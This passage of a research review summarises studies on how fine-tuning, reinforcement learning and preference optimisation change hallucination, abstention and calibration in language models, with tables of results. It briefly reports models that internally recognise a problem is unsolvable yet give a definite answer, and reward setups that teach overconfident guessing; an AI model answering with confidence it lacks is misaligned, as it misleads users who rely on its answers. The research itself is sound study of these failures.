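This account correctly predicts the order of the four conditions but not the sizes of the effects. The squares of 0.71 and 0.45 differ by a factor of about 2.5, so a million random identifiers should do roughly as much damage as 400,000 name-like facts. In the experiment, they did less damage than 10,000 name-like facts. Kaplan and colleagues say their account is qualitative and predicts only the ordering.

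The results are strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause, at least up to a million facts. They also count against indiscriminate guessing, but they don't rule out a narrower kind of copied behaviour. A model might learn to guess about places whose names resemble those it guessed about in training, which would produce the same gradient. The experiment used a single kind of question, so it doesn't explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage spread from one kind of question to another.

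Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, suggest shared wording as a possible explanation for that spread. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth year, death year, university and major of invented people, then fine-tuned it on reasoning tasks about other people it had never seen. They tested it on variants of each task about the people it knew. When the wording was similar to the training task, accuracy fell by 18.8 points if the question had the same meaning and 16.6 if it had a different one. When the wording was different, accuracy fell by 6.7 and 5.9 points, respectively. Overlap in wording mattered much more than overlap in meaning, and short factual questions often share many words.

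Dang and colleagues also examined the model's attention layers, which control how much it draws on each earlier token. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name when it began its answer. Penalizing changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors, which suggests that this shift was partly a cause. Moving known facts to the end of training also helped. When those facts made up a fifth of the data, accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy improved even for attributes that the late examples didn't cover, so much of the lost knowledge was probably still stored but harder to retrieve.

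Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) conclude instead, in *How do language models learn facts?*, that the damage from fine-tuning occurs in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately and seem to store many of the facts. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and then fine-tuned them on new people. The models' knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, but their attention patterns changed little. A toy network with no attention layers reproduced the main result.

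An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues fits this better. Training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. Training only the attention layers caused almost none, but the model then learned just 1% of the new facts, so this result is weak evidence about what would happen if attention-only training did teach the model new facts. Both mechanisms could also contribute, since later attention layers take the output of earlier feed-forward layers as input.

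Zucchet and colleagues also saw most of the damage before their models had learned much about the new people, whereas Gekhman and colleagues saw it afterwards. The composition of the data doesn't fully explain this difference. Zucchet and colleagues mostly fine-tuned on new people alone, but mixing in the original people didn't prevent the initial drop. Early stopping may therefore protect some models better than others.

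### Guessing about unfamiliar things

These experiments mostly concern facts that a model once knew. Schulman's conjecture also covered questions that the model could never answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested such questions in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

Kang and colleagues hypothesized that when a model is trained on an example it has no knowledge about, it can't easily connect the question with the answer, but it can reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess", which is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples. In SFT, this distribution is how often each answer occurs among those examples. They predicted that a model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

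Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In both training sets, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but were half B and half C in the second. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards equal probabilities for all four letters and the second towards half B and half C. The training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples determined how the models guessed.

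The same thing happened with trivia questions that had written answers. A model trained on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the training answer for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", the model answered unfamiliar questions that way instead. Methods that train models to abstain are based on this effect.

This supports the core of Schulman's conjecture, that examples beyond a model's knowledge teach it how to respond when it lacks the answer. It doesn't show that the model guessed less before fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues found that during pretraining, as soon as their models began to learn facts about the people in the data, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. SFT on unfamiliar answers may therefore continue a tendency that began in pretraining.

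### How large the effect is in practice

Most of these experiments deliberately add many unknown facts, and ordinary fine-tuning data may not contain as many. Schulman had predicted that training a model on a larger model's answers would make it hallucinate more, and gave as an example Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples, then tested it on 229 questions about facts it had reliably recalled in an earlier check.

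The base model got 82.1% of the questions right in this test. Accuracy rose to 86.9% after three passes and fell to 79.5% after five. The final model was therefore 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the base model.

The 7.4 points are the drop in recall during further training, after fine-tuning had already improved it. The 2.6 points are the net loss compared with the base model, so they better measure whether SFT as a whole created errors. That loss was small, and stopping after three passes would have produced a gain instead. Recall ended 3.1 points above its starting level with self-distillation, and 4.3 points above it when only the attention layers were trained.

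Fine-tuning can also cause some forgetting even when the training data contains no wholly unknown facts. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown facts. About 21% of the 34,426 facts that had been HighlyKnown dropped to a lower category. Some of these drops are due to chance, since categories also shift when the same model is tested twice. But enough other facts moved up that the number of HighlyKnown facts rose to almost 50,000. A study that tracks only the facts a model initially knew best would miss these gains.

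Fine-tuning can still cause errors when unknown facts make up a small share of the data overall. Dang and colleagues trained for only three passes, a typical schedule, and replaced the facts about one attribute with facts about unknown people. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model knew. Accuracy fell slowly at first as the unknown share rose if some known examples of the attribute remained in the data, but if none remained, even a small number of unknown examples reduced it severely. This suggests that a few examples from an obscure specialist field could do more harm than a larger number scattered among familiar topics.

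In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) measured how much unknown material real instruction data contains. They split the volunteer-written responses in OASST1 into separate claims and questioned the base model Qwen 3 4B about each one. The model could consistently recall 79% of the claims that required knowledge, so SFT on these responses would train it to state the other fifth without reliably knowing them.

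Becker and colleagues then rewrote the data to vary the share of known claims, keeping the same prompts and including 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions in each version. They checked the trained models' biographies of 500 people against Wikipedia. The number of unsupported claims below is calculated from their other figures.

| Known share of the factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
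|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 |

This is the closest test of Schulman's conjecture on realistic data, and it supports the conjecture. All three models were trained on the same number of abstentions, but the one trained only on claims it knew abstained far more often. Training on unknown claims had apparently taught the others to answer even when they lacked the knowledge. In a related comparison, Becker and colleagues found that when a model trained on known claims declined to write a biography, ordinary SFT almost always led to hallucination on the same biography.

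One drawback was that the most cautious model also produced the fewest true claims. The effect also wasn't proportional to how much of the training set was known: the share of claims that were supported was 51.8% for the fully known set, 39.5% for the half-known set and 39.1% for the wholly unknown set. Becker and colleagues tested this on only one small model and one small dataset, and they didn't control for the fully known responses containing more claims on average.

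According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta tried to avoid this problem by aligning the instruction data for its Llama 3 models with what the models had learned in pretraining. Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers. This could teach the model to recognize what it doesn't know, but a badly chosen reward can also teach factual errors.

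## The view that reinforcement learning creates factual errors

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores only a model's final answer, but it changes the probability of everything the model wrote to reach that answer. This is often an advantage in mathematics, because a model that tries a wrong approach and abandons it has practised a useful skill. Recalling a fact usually involves no such search. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) argue in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that models trained this way on factual questions memorize false statements from their own reasoning.

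One example is a question whose answer is Mount Everest. In its reasoning, the model says the mountain is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both claims and gives the right answer. The automatic check rewards the whole response, including the sentence about Arizona. If the model memorizes that sentence, it becomes more likely to choose Arizona when someone asks where Everest is.

How strongly training reinforces the sentence depends on the model's other responses to the same question. Atmakuru and Goyal used a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As in Olmo 3's training, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores. The result, called the response's advantage, applies equally to every token in the response. If one of eight responses is right, its advantage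 is about 2.65, whereas if seven are right, each of those gets about 0.38. A false statement in the only correct response to a hard question therefore gets seven times as much reinforcement as one in a correct response to the easy question.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, analyse this kind of reward mathematically. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all its responses score 0, so training has no better response to reinforce and the error stays. This explains how reinforcement learning can fail to remove an error. To explain how it could create one, Li and Ng argue that when right answers are rare, a model must keep its responses varied to find them, and that varied responses contain more falsehoods. This second argument is less secure, because RLVR often concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers.

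### Testing for memorized falsehoods

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families on two sets of 3,609 factual questions. One set came from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. Most of those facts were probably already in the models' training data, so this training started from finished assistants. The other set, QuALITY, contains questions about particular articles and short books. For these questions, the researchers started from base models, trained them on the texts, and applied a round of SFT before reinforcement learning.

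For each training question with both correct and incorrect responses, they picked a correct one at random and had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, find a false statement in the response's reasoning. In a sample of correct responses, between 27% and 55% of the sentences contained a false statement.

They then turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one option and three plausible alternatives. Recall is how often a model picks the falsehood. The memorization score compares recall in the copies of the model saved before and after the falsehood appeared in training:

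memorization score = average recall in all later copies − recall in the last copy before

If a model picked a falsehood 40% of the time before training and 44% on average afterwards, the score would be 4 points. A model might drift towards its own mistakes during training even without being rewarded for them, so Atmakuru and Goyal used two controls: falsehoods from 1,000 questions per dataset that they kept out of training, and falsehoods from responses that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives the average scores across the six models.

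| Where the false statement came from | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses used in training | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Responses to questions kept out of training | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Incorrect responses used in training | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Across both datasets, recall rose by 4.83 points for reinforced falsehoods and by 0.17 for those from questions outside training. The models also wrote the falsehoods in the bottom row during training, but mostly became no more likely to pick them. The reward for the answer that followed a false statement probably explains the effect, since merely writing the statement can't.

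On TriviaQA, the only dataset with enough retractions to test, falsehoods that a model retracted scored almost the same as those it did not, differing by at most 0.18 points in any model. A manual check found that about one label in ten was wrong, but that error rate would have shrunk a real difference by only about a fifth.

Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above", which they treat as a form of abstention. Models chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often after a falsehood was reinforced. The average change was close to zero for falsehoods from questions outside training. Models chose the option about 8 points more often for falsehoods from incorrect responses, so the same training also taught them to reject some of their own errors.

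The effect lasted through a second pass over the data. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one Kaplan and colleagues used against forgetting, reduced the score by only 0.52 points on average. But its weight was 0.001, compared with 1 in their experiment, so a stronger penalty might help.

The main limitation is the multiple-choice test, because a model that picks a false option may never write that falsehood in a normal answer, as Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge. They also measured the probability the models assigned to each false statement when given the original question, which is closer to ordinary use. That probability rose sharply just after the falsehood was rewarded, with no comparable rise for the questions outside training. This doesn't show how many more false answers a user would see.

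Models also showed much of this recall before the reward, picking the false option about 74% of the time on QuALITY and 40% on TriviaQA, compared with 25% for random guessing. The QuALITY figure is probably inflated, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the alternatives without seeing the story and, in a sample of 200 questions, never included the true answer. Still, these results are better evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies false beliefs than that it creates them.

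A small subset of questions comes closer to showing that reinforcement learning creates factual errors. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 happened to include the true answer among the options. Before training, models picked the true answer on 27 of these and the falsehood on 8. After one pass of training, they picked the true answer on 15 and the falsehood on 14.

Meanwhile, the models improved at the task itself, with accuracy on new questions rising over two passes by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA. A developer who tracked only final answers would see this improvement but miss the false statements the model was learning about other things.

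If scoring only the final answer causes factual errors, scoring the reasoning steps should reduce them. Li and Ng tested this by checking each sentence of the reasoning against reference texts. When a sentence in a successful response contradicted those texts, training made it less probable. This reduced hallucination in small Qwen2.5 and Llama models and improved their performance in mathematics. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalized unsupported steps and also reduced hallucination, without losing accuracy.

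Atmakuru and Goyal argue that this remedy could discourage the trial and error that makes reasoning useful. A response that proposes a false claim and then retracts it is accurate as a whole, but the remedy would still penalize the false sentence.

### Fewer abstentions

Reinforcement learning can also increase false answers without teaching any false facts, by making models abstain less often. If every training question has an answer, "I don't know" is never rewarded. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured how this kind of training affects a model's responses to unanswerable questions.

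Researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems to make them unsolvable, often by deleting a condition. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number is 7. The rewrite removed the starting number, which left the problem with more than one solution. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer is correct if the numbers run from 27 to 44, but 7 is still correct if they run from 1 to 69.

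Shi and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 solvable problems. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Abstention, which they call refusal, fell in every model on all three test sets of unanswerable questions, by more than 80% in some cases.

That 80% is a relative fall from a low starting point. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before reinforcement learning and 8% after. Its rate of failing to abstain therefore rose from 70% to 92%, so most of the failure was present before reinforcement learning. These figures may also overstate the false answers, because the test counted only the exact reply "I don't know" as abstaining, even if the model explained what information was missing.

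The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the answer "I don't know" on those. The table compares the models after each kind of training. GSM8K is a set of solvable school mathematics problems.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable word problems, usual training | Same, with 10% unanswerable | GSM8K accuracy, usual training | Same, with 10% unanswerable |
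|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

After reinforcement learning that included unanswerable problems, three of the models abstained far more than they had before any reinforcement learning. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. The two versions of each model differed only in their training data, which is strong evidence that the lack of unanswerable problems caused the loss of abstention.

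Training on mathematics also changed how the models handled other subjects. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, before the training and on 94% after it. But Shi and colleagues didn't test factual questions that have answers, so it's unclear whether the models learned to recognize unanswerable questions or began to abstain on factual questions generally.

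*AbstentionBench* tests abstention more broadly, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise and others leave out necessary information. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Another language model judges the replies, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

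The benchmark was run on saved models from each post-training stage of Tülu 3, an open assistant built on Llama 3.1. SFT and DPO raised abstention on most types of question, although SFT sharply lowered it on questions with missing context. RLVR then reduced abstention. Results for the larger, 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with these. This comparison links the decline to RLVR but, unlike the experiment by Shi and colleagues, can't show which feature of RLVR was responsible.

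The best-known figure from *AbstentionBench*, a 24% average drop in abstention after "reasoning fine-tuning", is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. It comes from comparing two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. DeepSeek trained one of the two, a Llama model, to imitate the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, without using reinforcement learning. That model's drop in abstention is therefore an effect of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

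The same two models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't abstain when a problem is unsolvable. In such cases, teaching the model more facts wouldn't help, because its error is to answer despite its doubt.

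### Conflicting results from reasoning models

DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 had improved on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. OpenAI reported that its own reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to explain this apparent conflict in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*

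The OpenAI figures come from the system card, a safety and performance report, published with o3 (OpenAI, 2025). On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 answered 59% of questions correctly and 33% incorrectly, compared with 47% and 16% for o1. If both rates are shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. o3 therefore answered 29 more questions in every hundred, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and said that the cause needed more research.

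Both o1 and o3 had extensive reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The two companies' reports also conflict less than they seem to, because DeepSeek's result concerned accuracy, and o3 was more accurate than o1 too. A model that abstains less can get more questions right and also more wrong.

Yao and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the order of training. They sorted twelve reasoning models by how developers had trained them to reason, then compared each with a non-reasoning counterpart on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. DeepSeek-R1 belongs to the group that had SFT on reasoning examples followed by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was 28.5%, compared with 23.8% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

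| Reasoning training | Models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy (points) | Change in TriviaQA accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

They conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it, partly because models trained with only one stage repeat flawed reasoning more often. DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, repeated a flawed line of thought in 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA responses, compared with 5.6% for a model that had both stages. It was also more likely to give a final answer that didn't match its own reasoning.

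In one of these failures, DeepMath-Zero was asked about a line of dialogue in *House of the Dragon* and repeated an invented quotation until it ran out of space, without ever giving an answer. An accuracy score counts such an unfinished response the same as an abstention or a false answer. The large drops in accuracy for models with only reinforcement learning may therefore include many unfinished responses. The gains for the full sequence also don't rule out an increase in wrong answers like the one in o3.

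The comparisons are also uneven. Most models in the two groups that did worse were compared with base models, which received worked examples in their prompts. Only one of the four models in the successful group was compared with a base model. Another, Qwen3-32B, was compared with itself with reasoning mode switched off, which tests the benefit of reasoning before answering rather than the effect of a training stage. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on released models and that a proper test would control the data and training settings.

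Li and Ng compared the same two DeepSeek models and instead found that R1 hallucinated more than V3 on three benchmarks. In two of them, the models write answers that a judge model rates for truthfulness. In the third, HaluEval, they choose which of two given answers is correct. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. So R1 may be better at recalling obscure facts but more easily misled when it has to judge a claim.

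Their broader finding, that hallucination rose in all six pairs of models they tested, is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it seems, because four of the six reasoning models had learned by imitating R1's written reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that researchers still debate whether models with the full sequence of training hallucinate more.

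For long answers, the choice of reward seems to matter more than whether a model was trained with reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, reports that reasoning models hallucinated substantially more than other models when writing at length. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward accuracy, detail and relevance together, and the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 points across six benchmarks. Rewarding factual precision alone had led the model to write less detailed or less relevant answers.

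### Shorter reasoning

The longer a model reasons, the more chances it has to settle on an answer when it should abstain. *AbstentionBench* found some sign of this in s1.1, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5. Raising the limit on its reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention either got worse or did not improve.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that across six model families, the gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in reasoning models than in their instruction-tuned versions. The reasoning models typically identified missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but then continued, often with another attempt to solve the problem.

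The researchers therefore designed a reward that favours stopping once the model has noticed the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here "correct" is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model correctly abstains and first mentions missing information in its fifth sentence. If its reasoning is 20 sentences long, it gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 15/20 = 0.625. If it stops after six, it gets about 0.92.

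Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models with this reward, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Reasoning became 44% shorter on average, and the rate of abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 15 to 18 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's averages is used. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A simple length penalty also increased abstention, but it lowered accuracy by about 9 points.

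A reward for correctness alone, with no penalty for length, also improved abstention substantially, yet it shortened the reasoning on unanswerable questions by only about 7%. The results therefore don't show that long reasoning had been causing the failure to abstain. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and all three rewards gave credit for abstaining on them. As in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, that credit may account for most of the gain.

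## The view that post-training changes confidence more than knowledge

A model can give the same wrong answer before and after post-training but assign it a much higher probability afterward. Some researchers think this is the main effect of post-training on factual questions. In their view, the model's knowledge changes little, but its confidence no longer indicates which answers to trust. Post-training would then make the model more confident in errors that began in pretraining, without creating many new ones.

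OpenAI drew attention to this in its 2023 report on GPT-4, whose good calibration on multiple-choice questions worsened after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked for similar figures in the public reports on nine later releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from small open models.

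### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bands by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a probability of 0.9, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.5, and 20 of those (50%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

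A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful. The model in the example got 65 questions right, so if it had given every answer a probability of 0.65, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence couldn't have been used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

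Confidence can mean the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, or the number that the model outputs when asked how sure it is. Post-training can affect these differently.

### Why pretraining should produce calibrated answers

Pretraining adjusts the probability of each token to match real text, so it isn't surprising that base models are calibrated when the answer is a single letter. Calibration on open-ended questions is harder to explain, because the model assigns separate probabilities to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", even though they mean the same thing.

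In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose a reason base models might be calibrated over meanings too. To measure a model's confidence, they sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and take the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

Suppose that on all the questions where a model has a confidence of c = 70%, its main answer is right only a = 60% of the time. The model could lower its training loss by making that answer less likely on all these questions, however it is worded. Multiplying the probability of every wording by e^τ, and rescaling so that the probabilities still add up to 1, changes the average loss by

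ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a = 0.1, so a small negative τ reduces the loss. The best value of τ lowers confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. If confidence and accuracy were equal, no such change would help. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no reweighting of this kind can lower its loss. Kalai and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why δ should be small after pretraining.

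Pretraining can make this correction only if the model can learn it. The model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris less likely it has to adjust its first token, which requires estimating how likely it is to end up answering Paris. It can make this estimate without determining whether Paris is right. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model with such estimates could make the correction with little extra computation, but they have only partial proofs that pretraining would find it.

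Under the theory, a model may lose calibration in two ways. Reinforcement learning and DPO train on rewards or preferences instead of the probability of real text, so the argument about loss no longer applies. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, can also break calibration because the model often can't predict its answer until it has done the reasoning.

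Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version with only SFT was better calibrated than the version that also had DPO.

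Reasoning made base models underconfident in mathematics. Their most common answer to a school problem was almost always right, but its share of the 50 attempts was often much lower than its accuracy. In another test, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, which answers a base model would give. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated, as the theory implies.

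The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't imply that the model must become overconfident. It also leaves the effect of SFT uncertain. SFT trains on next-token prediction, so it should preserve calibration on questions like those in its own data, but trivia questions may be quite unlike that data. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested saved models from each post-training stage of Olmo 2 on trivia and found that every stage, including SFT, was worse calibrated than the base model. It measured confidence by average token probability, which may also explain part of the disagreement with the Mistral result.

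### Near-certain errors

Huang and colleagues, whose count of errors with a probability of at least 0.95 appeared earlier, report the largest effects. They compared five matched pairs of models on 22,267 questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and the rest came from TriviaQA. The table gives each figure before and after post-training. The column for near-certain answers is calculated from their counts.

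| Model | Accuracy | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 9.7 → 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 4.2 → 40.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 1.8 → 26.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 1.7 → 26.4 |
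| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 6.6 → 37.1 |

After post-training, near-certain errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Near-certain right answers also increased, from 1,406 to 4,996 in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose from about one in thirty to between one in ten and one in four. The increase in near-certain errors therefore didn't happen just because the models became more certain of everything they knew.

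The 0.95 threshold is less strict than it sounds, because it applies to the average probability per token. A four-token answer with an average of 0.95 has a total probability of about 0.81. A well-calibrated model can therefore make some errors above the threshold, but this is true of base models too.

Huang and colleagues also ran the test on each stage of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.

| Stage | Near-certain errors, out of all questions | Near-certain right answers, out of all questions | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
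|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28% | 6.49% | 4% |
| SFT | 1.16% | 13.25% | 8% |
| DPO | 2.79% | 21.29% | 12% |
| RLVR | 3.83% | 24.62% | 13% |

Every stage added near-certain errors, and DPO added the most. Answers stayed about three tokens long, so length can't explain the trend.

The results for a second family, Zephyr, are less clear. Its near-certain errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in full sentences, and uncertainty about ordinary words such as "official" lowered its average probability. Huang and colleagues argue that the model had still become more certain, since its first token was easier to predict. But the first token of a sentence is often just "The", so its predictability is weak evidence that the model is sure of the fact.

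### Why preference optimization might raise confidence

Huang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the DPO loss. Let Δ be how far training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and β a constant that sets the strength of the preference. The loss on each pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, and its slope is

−β · σ(−βΔ)

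The slope is negative for every value of Δ, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Even when the model doesn't know the fact that the two responses concern, it can widen the gap by becoming more certain of one of them. However, the slope quickly becomes less steep as the gap grows, falling from 0.5β when βΔ is 0 to about 0.018β when βΔ is 4. The formula therefore doesn't show how much overconfidence a normal amount of training would cause.

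To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct more DPO training, with and without a cap on the gap. The cap was lower when the starting model was less certain.

| Passes through the data | Near-certain errors without cap | With cap | Accuracy without cap | With cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
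| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The comparison supports their explanation when training is prolonged, but after one pass the cap removed only 2.4% of near-certain errors. Without the cap, the extra training also lowered accuracy, so it damaged more than the model's confidence.

Another possible explanation is the reward models used in reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier research in which these models favoured confident responses, correct or not. Benchmarks that reward guessing could also encourage overconfidence.

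### Problems with the evidence on near-certain errors

The chat format explains part of the increase, as the earlier Mistral-7B counts showed. Huang and colleagues ran the same check on two other models, using a prompt containing only the question and "A:". The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare prompt | Share of the increase that remained |
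|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

They conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the overconfidence. Their figures don't support this for Llama or Qwen, where removing the chat format eliminated most of the increase. But even with the bare prompt, the post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models.

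The prompts also differed, although Huang and colleagues describe them as identical. Their appendix shows that the base models were told to answer with only a name and then given two worked examples. The post-trained models received the bare prompt, which had neither. They may therefore have written longer answers, which would tend to lower their measured confidence, so the test can't show precisely how much of the increase comes from the weights.

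The paper's counts are also inconsistent. The Llama-3.1-8B base model makes 38 near-certain errors in the main comparison, 23 in a breakdown by dataset and 63 in the comparison of Tülu 3's stages, all on the same 22,267 questions. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35-fold in the main comparison but 10-fold in the breakdown. Every version shows at least a tenfold increase for assistants in their chat format, so the existence of an increase is much more certain than its size.

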